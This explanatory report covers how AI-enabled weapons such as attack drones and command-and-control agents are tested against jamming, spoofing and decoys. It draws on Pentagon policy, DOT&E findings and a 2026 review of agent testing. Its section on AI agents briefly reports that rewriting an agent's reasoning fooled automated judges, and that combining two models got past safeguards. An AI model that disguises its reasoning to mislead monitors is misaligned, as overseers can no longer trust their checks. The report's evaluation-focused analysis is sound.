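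Simulation comes next, because it can cover rare and dangerous conditions. A computer can simulate ten thousand sorties overnight, including a hundred in which the link fails two seconds before impact. Testers can also put real crews at simulated controls, or fly a real drone against simulated enemies. The manual requires checks on how accurately the simulation represents the weapon and its surroundings. The simplest check is to fly some of the same missions for real and compare the results.

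Mathematical proof can help verify some parts of the software, and the Department of Defense recommends it alongside physical testing. Engineers might prove that the drone's software can never arm the warhead without a command from the crew. It is much harder to see how they could prove that a model will recognise a tank under a net, because nobody can specify exactly what every such tank looks like.

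Some weapons are too dangerous to test fully in the open and too complicated to simulate convincingly. Porter and colleagues suggest treating them like junior doctors, who practise under supervision and take on riskier work as they prove themselves. An army could first use a drone only for reconnaissance, while its software recorded which vehicles it would have attacked. Analysts could then compare those choices with what was really there. But the enemy may behave differently towards a drone it knows won't attack.

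### 108 flights or nine

For the live flights, testers have to decide which conditions to combine. The invented drone's test has four:

- Control-link jamming is absent, weak or strong.
- Satellite navigation is available, denied or false.
- Decoys are present or absent.
- The flight takes place by day or at night.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, and flying each three times takes 108 sorties. If every sortie destroys the drone, the army needs 108 drones, as well as crews, targets and several weeks on a range.

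Testers can also start with far fewer. The Department of Defense mentions combinatorial testing, which systematically tries out how different inputs interact. One version covers every pair of settings at least once, and the drone needs only nine sorties for that:

| Sortie | Control-link jamming | Satellite navigation | Decoys | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Available | Absent | Day |
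| 2 | None | Denied | Present | Night |
| 3 | None | False | Absent | Night |
| 4 | Weak | Available | Present | Night |
| 5 | Weak | Denied | Present | Day |
| 6 | Weak | False | Absent | Day |
| 7 | Strong | Available | Absent | Day |
| 8 | Strong | Denied | Absent | Night |
| 9 | Strong | False | Present | Day |

Any two settings of different conditions, such as strong jamming and night, occur together in at least one of the nine sorties. The sorties are therefore good at finding a fault that appears every time two settings are combined. For example, a drone that loses its satellite signal might navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures taken in daylight. It would get lost in the dark, so sorties 2 and 8 would fail. Sortie 5, flown by day without satellite navigation, would succeed, and so would sortie 4, flown at night with it. This pattern would point engineers to the combination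 of darkness and denied satellite navigation.

The nine sorties can't give a success rate for any combination, because each combination is flown at most once. They may also miss an intermittent fault. If false navigation and strong jamming together crash the drone 30 per cent of the time, sortie 9 has a 70 per cent chance of missing the fault, and no other sortie contains that pair. A fault that needs strong jamming, false navigation and darkness would never appear, because sortie 9 takes place by day. If sortie 9 does fail, testers can't tell from the result alone whether the jamming, the false position, the decoys or bad luck caused it.

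The full 108 sorties are much better for measuring the average effect of each condition, since 36 of them have strong jamming and another 36 have none. They are still poor for measuring a particular combination of conditions, because each combination gets only three attempts. A drone that hits only 15 per cent of the time in one combination would still hit at least once in three attempts about 39 per cent of the time.

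The order of the flights can also bias the results. If testers fly all the sorties without jamming in the first week and all the jammed ones in the third, the crews will have two more weeks of practice when the jamming starts, and the jamming will look less harmful than it is. Flying the sorties in random order avoids this.

### Why some flights need no interference

Flights without interference show how much of the failure is due to the opponent. Suppose a drone hits its target 2 times in 10 under jamming. If it hits 8 times in 10 without jamming, the jamming appears to cause most of the misses. If it hits only 3 times in 10 without jamming, most of the misses have another cause, which the engineers should probably fix first.

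The balanced plan of 108 sorties includes only six with no jamming, navigation interference or decoys, which is too few to measure the drone's ordinary performance well. A team with the same number of drones might instead fly the nine pairwise sorties, 20 with no interference, 40 that repeat the four most worrying combinations ten times each, and 24 against a red team. That would leave 15 to test the fixes. The team could no longer compare all 36 combinations evenly, but it would learn more about the conditions that matter most.

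Testers should also measure whether the interference reached the drone. If a hill blocks the jamming signal, a successful flight is not evidence that the drone can resist jamming. A receiver on the drone could record the strength of the interference on each flight, so that analysts could exclude flights labelled "strong jamming" in which little interference reached the drone.

### Letting the red team choose

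All the flights described so far follow a script. Because the testers know what the opponent will do and when, they can repeat a condition and compare two versions of the software fairly, but they test the weapon only against actions that the script's writers thought of.

A red team that can choose its own methods is better at finding surprises, as the Marines showed with DARPA's security camera. The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction between cooperative and adversarial tests. In a cooperative test, people try to defeat the system under conditions that its owner and the testers have agreed on. In an adversarial test, they act as the enemy while a unit carries out its mission. An adversarial test can still follow a script, though, and the requirement to represent "validated" courses of action could encourage that. Testers limited to validated courses of action would probably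 not have hidden under a cardboard box, as two of the Marines did. A sensible plan would use the validated methods in the scripted flights and then let the red team go beyond them.

The red team needs time to study the weapon, equipment that a real enemy could obtain, and a reason to win. It also needs limits, because a team that can read the drone's source code and visit the crew's tent will find weaknesses that few enemies could exploit. Testers might give it one crashed drone, two weeks and the sort of materials a rifle company could collect from nearby farms. They should tell the crew that interference is possible without revealing when it will come.

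Free play gives poor estimates of how often a trick works because both sides learn between flights. A tally of seven hits in ten flights may combine five easy early hits with two difficult later ones. When the red team finds a trick that seems to work, testers should repeat it in scripted trials. If vehicles beside hay bales seem to confuse the drone, testers can fly ten sorties with the bales and ten without, and measure the difference.

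Porter and colleagues also propose measuring how fast each side adapts. Let *a* be the time an opponent takes to find a new method after each fix, and *f* the time the weapon's owner takes to notice that method and counter it. If the two sides keep taking turns, the share of time in which the weapon is vulnerable is:

V = f / (f + a)

If the enemy needs two weeks to find a way to defeat each version of a drone, and the owner then needs six weeks to fix it, the drone is vulnerable 75 per cent of the time. Two weeks is roughly Daniel Patt's figure for how long a new weapon keeps its full effect in Ukraine. Cutting the owner's time to one week reduces the share to about 33 per cent. The calculation assumes that every fix works completely and that the enemy has only one working method at a time, so the true figures could be worse. Buyers still have a reason to prefer a drone that its maker can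 update in a week over one that is slightly more accurate today.

### Testing the crew with the weapon

An operational test needs typical operators because they determine much of what happens after interference begins. The Department of Defense allows contractors' employees to take part only to the extent that they would support the system in real operations. A company engineer who has flown the drone for three years may recognise a false position from the way the map moves, while a soldier with five days of training may not notice it.

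The Department of Defense asks testers to measure how well users can predict the system's actions, interpret its decisions, and notice and react to unexpected behaviour. In the false-navigation sorties, testers could record how many crews noticed the problem before the drone reached the wrong field, and how long they took to stop it. They could also measure the crews' workload, since an operator who notices a warning while watching one drone may miss it while watching four. The manual also provides for physiological measurements of operators. But the Department acknowledges that its measures for people working with autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature, so testers should interview the crews as well.

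Tests of a weapon that selects its own targets also need to include its operators. Porter and colleagues point out that even a fully autonomous system gets its initial orders from a person. A crew that doesn't understand a drone's limits may send it to search a road full of refugees. The software might then work exactly as designed and still harm the refugees, and a test without a crew would not reveal that danger.

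### Finding the cause and telling commanders

After a miss, engineers need enough information to work out what went wrong. The drone should record its estimated position, what its model detected, what the operator saw and did, and which software it was running. Testers should separately track its true position. If the drone's estimate put it over the target when it was 400 metres away, the navigation was at fault, but if it was in the right place and dived at a decoy, the fault was in the model. In Alaska, the project's leader couldn't immediately say why the drones had done badly, and better records might have shortened the search for the cause.

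Porter and colleagues recommend building the recorder into the weapon, so that exercises and real missions also supply data. They also want testers to have the right to inspect the decision-making software, because they found that companies had already prevented this for several systems by claiming secrecy. An attack drone usually destroys its recorder on impact, so it would have to transmit its data in flight, and jamming may block the transmission. On a test range, a second aircraft filming from a distance would help.

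Testers then have to tell commanders where the weapon works. The Department of Defense wants them to identify the conditions beyond which a system can no longer support the mission, and requires reports to include the limitations of the test. For the drone, testers might usefully report that it hit 14 times out of 20 by day under weak jamming but only once in 10 attempts with false navigation, and that only three of those ten crews noticed the false navigation. They should add that nobody tested the drone in snow or with two jammers operating together. A company commander could do very little with just an overall score of "52 per cent effective".

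### Testing again after a change

A weapon that keeps changing needs repeated tests. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to decide in advance which changes will trigger new testing after troops receive the system. These might include a new sensor, a retrained model, a new enemy method, or a gradual shift in what the drone's camera records. Testers must also support returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if the new version malfunctions.

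The scripted flights are especially useful here because testers can repeat them with the new software. They should include some conditions in which the old version did well, since a fix for one problem can cause another. For example, a weapon whose model was retrained to detect targets under nets might start attacking haystacks. The red team should then try again, because a fix that stops one trick may not stop a very similar one.

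Repeating 108 sorties after every update would be impossible if updates arrived each week. Under the manual, testing should be automated as much as possible, but this is much easier with stored images and simulations than with live flights. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, expects some updates to arrive within hours or days and doubts that all of them can go back to a central test site during a war. At the launch of the CNAS report, which Air & Space Forces Magazine covered, he suggested considering whether to train people in front-line units to test AI themselves.

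A unit could reasonably check that a new model still recognises friendly vehicles and that the drone still returns when it loses its link, but it would struggle to reproduce every kind of enemy interference while fighting. Its commander might therefore accept a small change after a few hours of checks, but keep the old model on half the drones when the change is large, so that one bad update is less likely to disable them all.

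### How these tests go wrong

A vendor who helps choose the threats can make a weak weapon look strong without lying. If its engineers know which setting the jammer will use and when, they will naturally prepare for it. Cooperation is sensible early on, when everyone is trying to find faults. In tests before a purchase, the vendor should know the operating envelope and the safety limits, but testers should choose some of the conditions in secret, just as they withhold some of the test images.

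Another mistake is to judge the weapon by the accuracy of one component. For the invented drone, this would hide its problems with the link and navigation. The Department of Defense tries to prevent this mistake by requiring tests of the model as part of the whole system, including its crew.

Trials can also end too soon. When a link drops, a safety officer may take over and bring the drone home, so nobody finds out whether it would have returned, circled or attacked. Leaving these sorties out of the count can inflate the results. If the team flies 20 sorties, stops eight when the link fails and counts nine hits among the other 12, it might report a success rate of 75 per cent. If all eight stopped drones would have failed, the true rate is 45 per cent. Stopping early also prevents testers from seeing whether the crew could recover, which the Department of Defense requires them to evaluate.

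Safety officers need to stop some flights, but CNAS recommends broader test safety policies that account for how AI-enabled and autonomous systems differ from crewed ones. A large uncrewed aircraft is expensive to lose, but no pilot dies when it crashes, so testers may be able to let a failure continue longer and learn more from it. Letting failures continue would have helped DARPA test its dogfighting software, which pilots kept switching off, only if the agency had been willing to fly it with nobody aboard.

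People near a test can still get hurt. The drone in Alaska narrowly missed a group of soldiers, and the boat in California threw a man into the water. The Department of Defense notes that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards designers, developers and testers. Testers who want to let a drone keep flying after it loses its link should use an inert warhead and an empty range, and fit a cut-off that works even if jamming or a software fault has disabled everything else.

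## How far does a test result hold in combat?

Suppose an attack drone hit its target in 14 of 20 daytime trials under weak jamming. A company commander who reads this result wants to know how often the drone will hit next month, in a different place and against different opponents. The result helps predict that only if the trials resembled combat closely enough.

Engineers use an assurance case to argue that a test result will hold in combat. For the drone, the claim might be that it hits its target at least 40 per cent of the time by day under weak jamming, and the evidence is the 14 hits in the test. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim: the range's jammer was about as strong as the enemy's, the crews had ordinary training, and the software has not changed since.

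Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers collect evidence from one version of a system, under particular conditions and at a limited number of points. The evidence supports a claim about combat only as far as the version, conditions and points tested match what happens in combat. If nobody examines that match, a case can have a clear claim and plenty of evidence but only appear to provide assurance.

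The drone's test result could fail to hold in combat for several reasons. Twenty flights may be too few, the range's jammer may be a poor imitation of the enemy's, a simulation may have been inaccurate for conditions the flights didn't cover, or the drone or the enemy may have changed since the trial.

### How many flights are enough?

The simplest case is a weapon that never fails in its trials. If R is its true reliability, the chance that it succeeds on any one flight, and the flights are independent, then the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A drone with a reliability of 0.80 has about an 11 per cent chance of ten perfect flights, and one with a reliability of 0.90 has about a 35 per cent chance. Ten perfect flights are therefore weak evidence that a drone works more than 90 per cent of the time.

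Testers who want to show a reliability of at least R need enough flights that a less reliable drone would be unlikely to get through them all by luck. If C is the confidence they want, they need:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(R) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a reliability of 90 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, this comes to about 21.9, so testers need 22 flights.

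| Reliability to show | Confidence | Flights needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 22 |
| 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 59 |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 299 |

If testers always use this rule at 90 per cent confidence, a drone that falls short of the required reliability will pass no more than 10 per cent of the time. This does not mean that a drone that passes has a 90 per cent chance of meeting that requirement.

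A rule that allows no failures often rejects good weapons. A drone that works 95 per cent of the time exceeds the 90 per cent requirement, but has only about a 32 per cent chance of flying 22 sorties without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they decide to do so beforehand and fly 38 sorties, which uses 16 more drones.

Nobody expects an attack drone to hit every time, so its requirement is lower. It needs at least 12 hits in 20 flights to show with 90 per cent confidence that it beats the 40 per cent success rate of the company's artillery. The drone's 14 hits are enough, although its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. But a drone with a true rate of 50 per cent would get 12 or more hits only about a quarter of the time, so a commander who rejected every drone that fell short would reject some that are better than the artillery.

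Large numbers of test encounters matter most for rare and serious errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone attacks a friendly vehicle in fewer than one encounter in a hundred, testers need 299 encounters without an attack. If they run only 20 and see no attack, the true rate could still be almost 14 per cent.

### What a combined score can hide

Suppose a team flies 20 sorties without interference and scores 18 hits, then flies four under jamming and scores one. The combined hit rate is 19 in 24, or 79 per cent, but the rate under jamming is 25 per cent.

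Even that 25 per cent is almost useless, because it comes from only four flights. An exact 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 1 to 81 per cent. The drone might fail nearly every time under jamming, or do almost as well as it does without jamming. Ten hits in 40 jammed sorties would also give a rate of 25 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 13 to 41 per cent.

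The combined score also depends on the schedule. If the team had flown four sorties without interference and 20 under jamming, the same two success rates would have produced a score of about 36 per cent. Someone who wants the drone to look good can therefore raise the score by adding easy sorties, even though the drone performs no better. The remedy is to report each condition separately, with its number of sorties and its interval, and to fly more sorties under the conditions that worry the commander. Concentrating sorties this way conflicts with covering many conditions, because three attempts at each of the 36 combinations described earlier leave a very wide interval for each.

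Flights also need to be independent for these calculations to work. Suppose the 20 flights took place in two batches of ten, each with one crew on one day. The flights in a batch share the weather, the operator and the position of the jammer, so their results tend to agree. Statisticians can estimate how many independent flights such a set is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

m is the number of flights in each batch, and ρ is the correlation between flights in the same batch. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 20 flights give about as much information as seven independent flights. If the team had made two flights a day for ten days, with a different crew each day, the 20 flights would have given about as much information as 17 independent ones.

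Testers can sometimes supplement their data with flights from earlier tests. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that validated evidence from developmental tests could count towards operational findings. This is reasonable for engine reliability, since an engine runs much the same whoever launches the drone, but less reasonable for how often crews notice a false position if the company's own engineers were at the controls.

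### One sample of the enemy

These calculations all assume that future flights will resemble past ones. Richard and colleagues write that established methods treat repeated trials as "independent draws from a stable process". Bad batteries roughly fit that description, because they turn up at about the same rate from month to month. But an enemy who has faced the drone for a month will keep using whatever worked against it and drop the rest, so the drone's success rate falls even though the drone hasn't changed.

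Twenty-two successful flights against one jammer sample the drone's performance 22 times but the enemy's methods only once. To show in the same way that the drone can resist at least 90 per cent of those methods, testers would have to pick 22 at random from all those the enemy will use. They cannot do this, because some of those methods do not exist yet. Excalibur, which passed its jamming tests years before it met Russian jamming in Ukraine, seems to have run into this problem.

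Flying more sorties against the same jammer does not show how the weapon will perform against a different one. Varying the jamming methods helps somewhat, as does having a red team look for new ones. Testers can also name the methods they tried when they report the result. Instead of "hits at least 40 per cent of the time under jamming", they can write "hits at least 40 per cent of the time against these three jammers, as of March". The second claim is less impressive, but it gives the commander a reason to check which jammers the enemy has acquired since then.

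### Too few jammers on the ranges

A trial can include only the interference that the test range can produce. In the fiscal 2024 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, DOT&E wrote that no American range had enough equipment to imitate a strong opponent's jamming of radar, GPS and data links. The ranges had too few pieces of equipment and too few types, so testers could not transmit as many signals as a modern battle would contain. The fiscal 2025 edition calls for more, and more varied, equipment of the same kinds, which suggests that the shortage had continued.

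These chapters are partly requests for money, so the office has a reason to emphasise shortages. But in 1983 GAO told Congress about a similar shortage, and the soldiers in Alaska had to use jammers built for Iraq and Afghanistan.

The equipment that the ranges do have can be too passive. According to DOT&E, most of their imitation radars transmit an enemy radar's signals but do not reproduce how the real radar processes returning signals or the logic that protects it from jamming. A transmitter that sends the same signal whatever US forces do is easier to defeat than a radar whose software reacts. DOT&E expects future enemy systems to include AI that adapts as it learns, which would widen the difference.

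Ranges also lack instruments to record all the radio signals in a trial. The office said this often prevents testers from working out why a system performed badly. If a drone loses its link while three jammers, a radar and a nearby town's phone masts are transmitting, testers without a recording may never find out which one caused it.

### What the law allows

Even with more jammers, American testers could not jam satellite navigation freely, because airliners and air ambulances use the same signals as the military and interference spreads beyond the test range. Responsible Statecraft reports that military tests have caused civilian and medical aircraft to lose navigation and drift off course, and that pilots declared emergencies in five of these incidents. In 2021 an anonymous air traffic controller reported that jamming at White Sands, a missile range in New Mexico, had left aircraft unable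 to navigate safely. The controller also said the military often refused to stop when nearby pilots asked.

Only White Sands and the Nevada Test and Training Range regularly host jamming of GPS and mobile phone signals, according to Defense One's *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* (2025), which cites a Joint Staff manual. Elsewhere, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must give permission and warn pilots, and by December it had issued only ten such warnings that year. The Army's special warfare school in North Carolina planned to take a drone course to a range in Alabama so that students could practise against electronic interference, but they would not be allowed to jam GPS there either. The school was preparing a request for more sites.

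The clearance process existed by 2011, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* gave guidance on jamming for tests, training and exercises. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2024 that testers could not jam and spoof GPS frequently, or on several ranges at once, sometimes because of FAA rules. A weapon that flies several hundred kilometres may cross more than one range, so these restrictions limit what testers can learn about a long flight under continuous interference.

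Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids people and companies to interfere deliberately with licensed or government radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates private use of the radio spectrum, says that the section does not bind the federal government. Government transmitters still need authorisation from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), according to its *Authorized Frequency Usage* (2021).

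The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (July 2026) explains when a company may test jammers against drones, or test how well a drone resists jamming, without breaking section 333. The work must be solely to test equipment intended for federal, state or local authorities. The company must have an experimental licence and control both the jammer and the equipment it jams, and it must not cause harmful interference to anyone else's radio. The ruling does not cover jamming of satellite navigation.

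Testing drones against their own jammers should help drone makers find weaknesses in their control links before the government tests them. But a company that owns both the drone and the jammer knows what jamming to expect, so its tests are closer to developmental testing than to a trial against a red team. A drone that passes all of these tests may still fail when it loses its satellite signal.

Testers can avoid much of the legal difficulty by working in a shielded room, where the signals can't escape. This works well for checking whether a receiver copes with a particular kind of jamming, but it can't reproduce a ten-kilometre flight with hills in the way and a tired crew at the controls. Another partial remedy is to combine real and simulated events. In what DOT&E calls open-air battle shaping, real aircraft fly against real ground equipment while a computer models the weapons, works out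 who would have been hit and removes them from the fight. The result then depends on how accurate the model is.

### Checking a simulation against real flights

Testers can simulate any number of jammers without disrupting anyone's navigation, but they first need to validate the simulation against real flights. They usually turn to simulation because real flights are scarce, and that scarcity also makes the simulation hard to validate.

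Suppose a simulation predicts that the drone will hit 80 per cent of the time under weak jamming, and ten live flights produce seven hits. The result fits that prediction well, but it is also consistent with a second simulation that predicts 50 per cent, because a drone with that hit rate would score seven or more hits about 17 per cent of the time. Running each simulation for ten thousand sorties would pin down its predicted hit rate to within about one percentage point, but would not show which simulation is right.

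Testers can learn more from each live flight if they compare it with the simulation in detail, instead of comparing only hits and misses. They might check the drone's position every second, the strength of the interference that reached it and the moment the link dropped. If the simulated drone keeps its link for two kilometres longer than the real one, engineers know which part of the model to examine. Testers should also record the prediction before the flight. If they adjust the model until it matches ten old flights, they need new flights to check it.

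Validation flights should include some unlike those the engineers used to build the model. A simulation that matches the drone perfectly on calm days over farmland may still be inaccurate for flights over a forest in the rain.

Poor test ranges also make simulations harder to check. A team that uses a simulation because it can't get a realistic jammer can't check the simulation against one either. DOT&E said that missing instruments often prevent testers from validating digital models of systems that depend on radio signals. Both editions of its chapter report that recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two models of enemy threats that the intelligence agencies had validated. Repeated runs with those two models would not show how a system performs against a third missile. Both editions also warn that opponents are developing weapons faster than the Department of Defense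 can produce validated models of them.

### The simulation that arrived after 1,000 aircraft

The F-35 is a piloted fighter, not an autonomous weapon, but its testers had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They needed to know how it would perform in battles that nobody could stage safely or affordably on an open range, so they used a detailed simulation of such battles called the Joint Simulation Environment.

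According to Schmidt and colleagues, the people who began the F-35 combat simulation underestimated the work and did not fully understand what a credible simulation would need. The programme abandoned the first design and started again. The second version allowed the F-35 to enter full-rate production, and Schmidt and colleagues consider it the standard for validated simulations of combat. But by the time it was ready, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft under a series of smaller production decisions. Engineers could still correct the faults that the operational tests then exposed, but at a higher cost than if testers had found them earlier.

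Part of that cost came from fixing aircraft that had already been built. In an invented example, if a correction costs $100,000 per aircraft, making it after 1,000 deliveries costs $100 million. Making it after the first 50 costs $5 million, and the remaining aircraft are built with the change. A late simulation matters less for a cheap drone whose faults are all in its software, because the maker can send the same update to a thousand drones almost as easily as to fifty.

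The simulation succeeded with the F-35 but was not ready for every use. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E still found shortfalls in how it represented surface-to-air, air-to-air and naval threats. A year later, DOT&E wanted more friendly and enemy systems added so that the simulation could represent the first night of a war against a strong opponent, as well as the effects of cyberattacks. Testers therefore have to state the purpose for which they are validating a simulation. It might be good enough to compare two tactics for an F-35 but still be a poor guide to how a swarm of drones would behave when the enemy jams all their links.

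DOT&E recommends testing autonomous systems on simulated ranges that connect to the real hardware or software. According to the earlier edition, this is useful for uncrewed boats because they have so many sensors and make so many decisions that live testing alone would be slow and sometimes unsafe. A simulator could present a boat with a tow rope ten thousand times in one night, but only if someone thought to include the rope.

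### Can a proof replace the tests?

In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), former White House cyber officials Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring argue that testing can never be enough. They compare it to checking a chain one link at a time. The longer the chain, the more likely somebody is to miss a weak link. A mathematical proof, they argue, can show that every link holds, however many there are. They claim it guarantees a system's behaviour in any conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined".

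Researchers used mathematical proofs to secure the flight software of a DARPA quadcopter, and expert teams then tried to hack it and failed. This is the best evidence that advocates of such proofs have. The result is useful for weapons because the National Academies committee thought that ordinary break-ins might be a larger risk than novel attacks on AI. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, while any number of failed hacking attempts could still miss a way in.

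A proof is limited by its assumptions. As the two authors say themselves, it begins by defining what the chain is made of and how much force it must withstand. The conclusion then holds for every case that satisfies those definitions, but may not hold in other cases.

Suppose engineers prove that the attack drone can arm its warhead only when its navigation system reports a position inside a permitted area. The proof covers every possible route, speed and sequence of commands, which no number of test flights could do. Then the enemy supplies a false satellite signal, and the navigation system reports a position inside the area while the drone is over a village. The warhead arms. The software has behaved as proved, because the proof covers only what happens once a position is reported and doesn't guarantee that the position is correct.

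Engineers could prove a better property, such as that the warhead will not arm if two separate navigation systems disagree by more than 200 metres. This would protect the village as long as the enemy could not mislead both systems in the same way. Testers have to run trials to find out whether the enemy can do so, because the answer depends on radio signals, cameras and terrain. A failed trial may also show engineers which property they should have proved.

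Richard and colleagues note that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property a proof needs, and recommend using proofs for the limits on a system's behaviour. This is a much smaller role than Rajan and Ring propose, though it would mean testers no longer have to look for some of the worst accidents.

### Evidence about last month's software

A trial tests one version of a weapon, but weapons can change quickly. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of the Aegis combat software, which the Navy updated on a ship at sea in 2024. Each update may improve the weapon, but it also makes the weapon in service less like the one that testers examined.

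Suppose the drone's maker updates it every month, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices. The chance that the drone is still free of such faults after a year is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54 per cent. Although the risk from each update is small, after 12 of them the original trial is weak evidence that the drone is still sound.

How much test evidence remains valid after a software update depends on what changed. Correcting the spelling on a menu leaves almost all of the evidence intact, but retraining the recognition model could change its response to any picture. Engineers can preserve more of the evidence by keeping the parts of the software separate. If they can show that a new recognition model doesn't affect navigation, the old navigation trials still count, and only the tests that depended on recognition need to be flown again.

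Test evidence also becomes outdated when the weapon stays the same. A new enemy jammer, the first snow, or a change in how crews use the drone can each invalidate the argument that it will perform in combat as it did in the trial, and none of these changes shows up in a version number.

### AI agents and 240 test practices

The newest military software changes in ways that are harder to track. In June 2026 the Department of Defense announced Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps and chooses its own tools and sources of information. The department promised rigorous testing.

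In a review published in August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined what such a promise could mean. They extracted 240 separate practices from 26 documents on testing, mostly American, British and NATO, and asked what each practice assumed about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents strain all of them.

| What established tests assume | Why an agent may not fit |
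|---|---|
| Testers can describe the possible behaviour and divide it into classes | It puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It decides which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems stays the same | It may gain new tools or helper agents in service |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small difference at one step alters all the later steps |
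| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its stored memory changes while its version number does not |
| The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text, which can pass errors along |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | It may act too fast, or change too much, for a supervisor to follow |

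An example shows why the classes in the first row matter. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both moves reassign one unit, so testers who sort behaviour by type might put them in the same class and test only one. If they test the maintenance move, they will miss the dangerous mistake.

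An agent's memory can also change its behavior after testing. Suppose an agent maintains the map of nearby ships for a naval force, and a new officer takes over at midnight. The officer inherits both the sensor observations and the agent's earlier conclusions from them, and may be unable to tell the two apart. Those conclusions also affect what the agent does next, so the system now behaves differently from the one that testers approved. Nothing prompts a new test, because nobody has installed new software. Wiping the memory every night would restore the tested system, but the officer would lose the continuous picture the agent was meant to provide.

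Results from testing agents separately may also not hold when the agents are combined. The review cites an experiment in which an attacker used two apparently safe AI models together and obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure does not predict how often a military system would fail, but it shows that testing each part separately is not enough.

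The review covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have better methods. It infers the strain on each assumption from what agents are like and how the tests work, rather than measuring it in tests. It also excludes simpler learned models, so its findings apply directly to planning software but only by analogy to the recognition model in an attack drone.

### Narrower claims, with an expiry date

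Richard and colleagues think that broad claims about agents, such as that a system is safe for command work, lack support, but that testers could support narrower ones as their methods mature. They set out ten of these narrower claims, which cover everything except human supervision. They leave that to research on how people work with machines.

Testing can support the claim that an agent can be trusted in a limited role. For example, testers might show that it can draft supply plans for a brigade on known roads, without claiming that it can choose targets. The idea comes partly from self-driving cars. Their makers specify the weather, roads and speeds each car is designed for, but commanders will find it harder to specify how an enemy will act.

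Testers can also judge the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. A supply plan may look sensible even though the agent based it on a report that headquarters had withdrawn. People can't read thousands of records of these steps, so researchers use other language models to grade them. No automated judge did well on every type of task in the first set of agent records that experts annotated to test these judges. A separate study found that changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing what it did, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The review therefore recommends automated judges for sorting and exploring records, but not for certifying a system.

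Software can also check certain actions against fixed rules before the actions take effect. For example, it could block any order that removes a screening unit until an officer approves it. Nobody has to predict what the agent will propose, but the check works only for dangers covered by a rule.

Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's behavior varies by running the same task many times from the same starting memory and recording the spread of the results. If the agent's later behavior falls well outside that spread, its operators have reason to investigate. Without the measurement, they could not tell a real change from ordinary variation.

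Some of this evidence can only come from use, so the review treats fielding an agent as a decision that commanders have to keep revisiting. It proposes that each piece of evidence expire under set conditions, and that a named person or office be responsible for whatever remains uncertain. One way to check whether an approval still holds is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it some of the same inputs as the agent in service, and compare what they do. If they differ too much, the approval lapses.

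The same idea would suit the attack drone. Testers could report that the result of 14 hits in 20 applies to version 7 of the software and expires when the maker retrains the model, when the enemy introduces a new jammer, or after three months, whichever comes first. The three-month limit matches Daniel Patt's estimate for radios in Ukraine. The limit might be a year on a quieter front.

When a test result expires, the drone may still work, but the commander no longer has good grounds for expecting 14 hits in 20 and might keep some artillery ready until somebody has flown a few more sorties. In the middle of a battle, the commander may reasonably decide to use the drones anyway.

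Richard and colleagues describe how much change should end an approval as the main unresolved question. If the threshold is too low, every update will send the drone back for testing, and tired officers will start signing extensions without reading them. If it is too high, approvals will remain in force long after the test evidence has stopped being true.

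## What testing do the rules require, and how much independent oversight remains?

Department of Defense policy requires armed systems with autonomous functions to be tested against an enemy's countermeasures, so an American officer who wanted to buy the hypothetical attack drone would have to get it tested this way. But the law guarantees that someone outside the officer's own service will check the tests only for the largest programmes, and since May 2025 the department has cut the office that carries out those checks.

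### What the law guarantees

By law, a major programme cannot move from its first small batches to full production until testers have completed an operational test and the test office has reported to Congress. Before then, according to POGO, a service is often limited to buying 10 per cent of the planned total. The law covers programmes above a certain cost and any others that the Secretary of Defense designates as major. The test office can add programmes to its oversight list, and has done so in the past when Congress asked.

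The law gives no general power to skip the operational test of a major programme. However, the Secretary can waive a full live-fire test, in which testers use real munitions to measure damage, by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

This system suits a fighter or an anti-aircraft gun better than a cheap drone. The Sergeant York was a single $4 billion programme, too large to overlook. An army could buy 10,000 drones at $5,000 each for $50 million, far too little to count as a major programme. If they all ran the same software, one countermeasure could still leave every infantry company without working drones at once.

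### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense policy fills part of this gap. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic developmental and operational testing of both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

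The directive also requires testers to show that a weapon completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or contact the operator before continuing. A drone whose control link has been jammed can't contact the operator, so it would have to stop.

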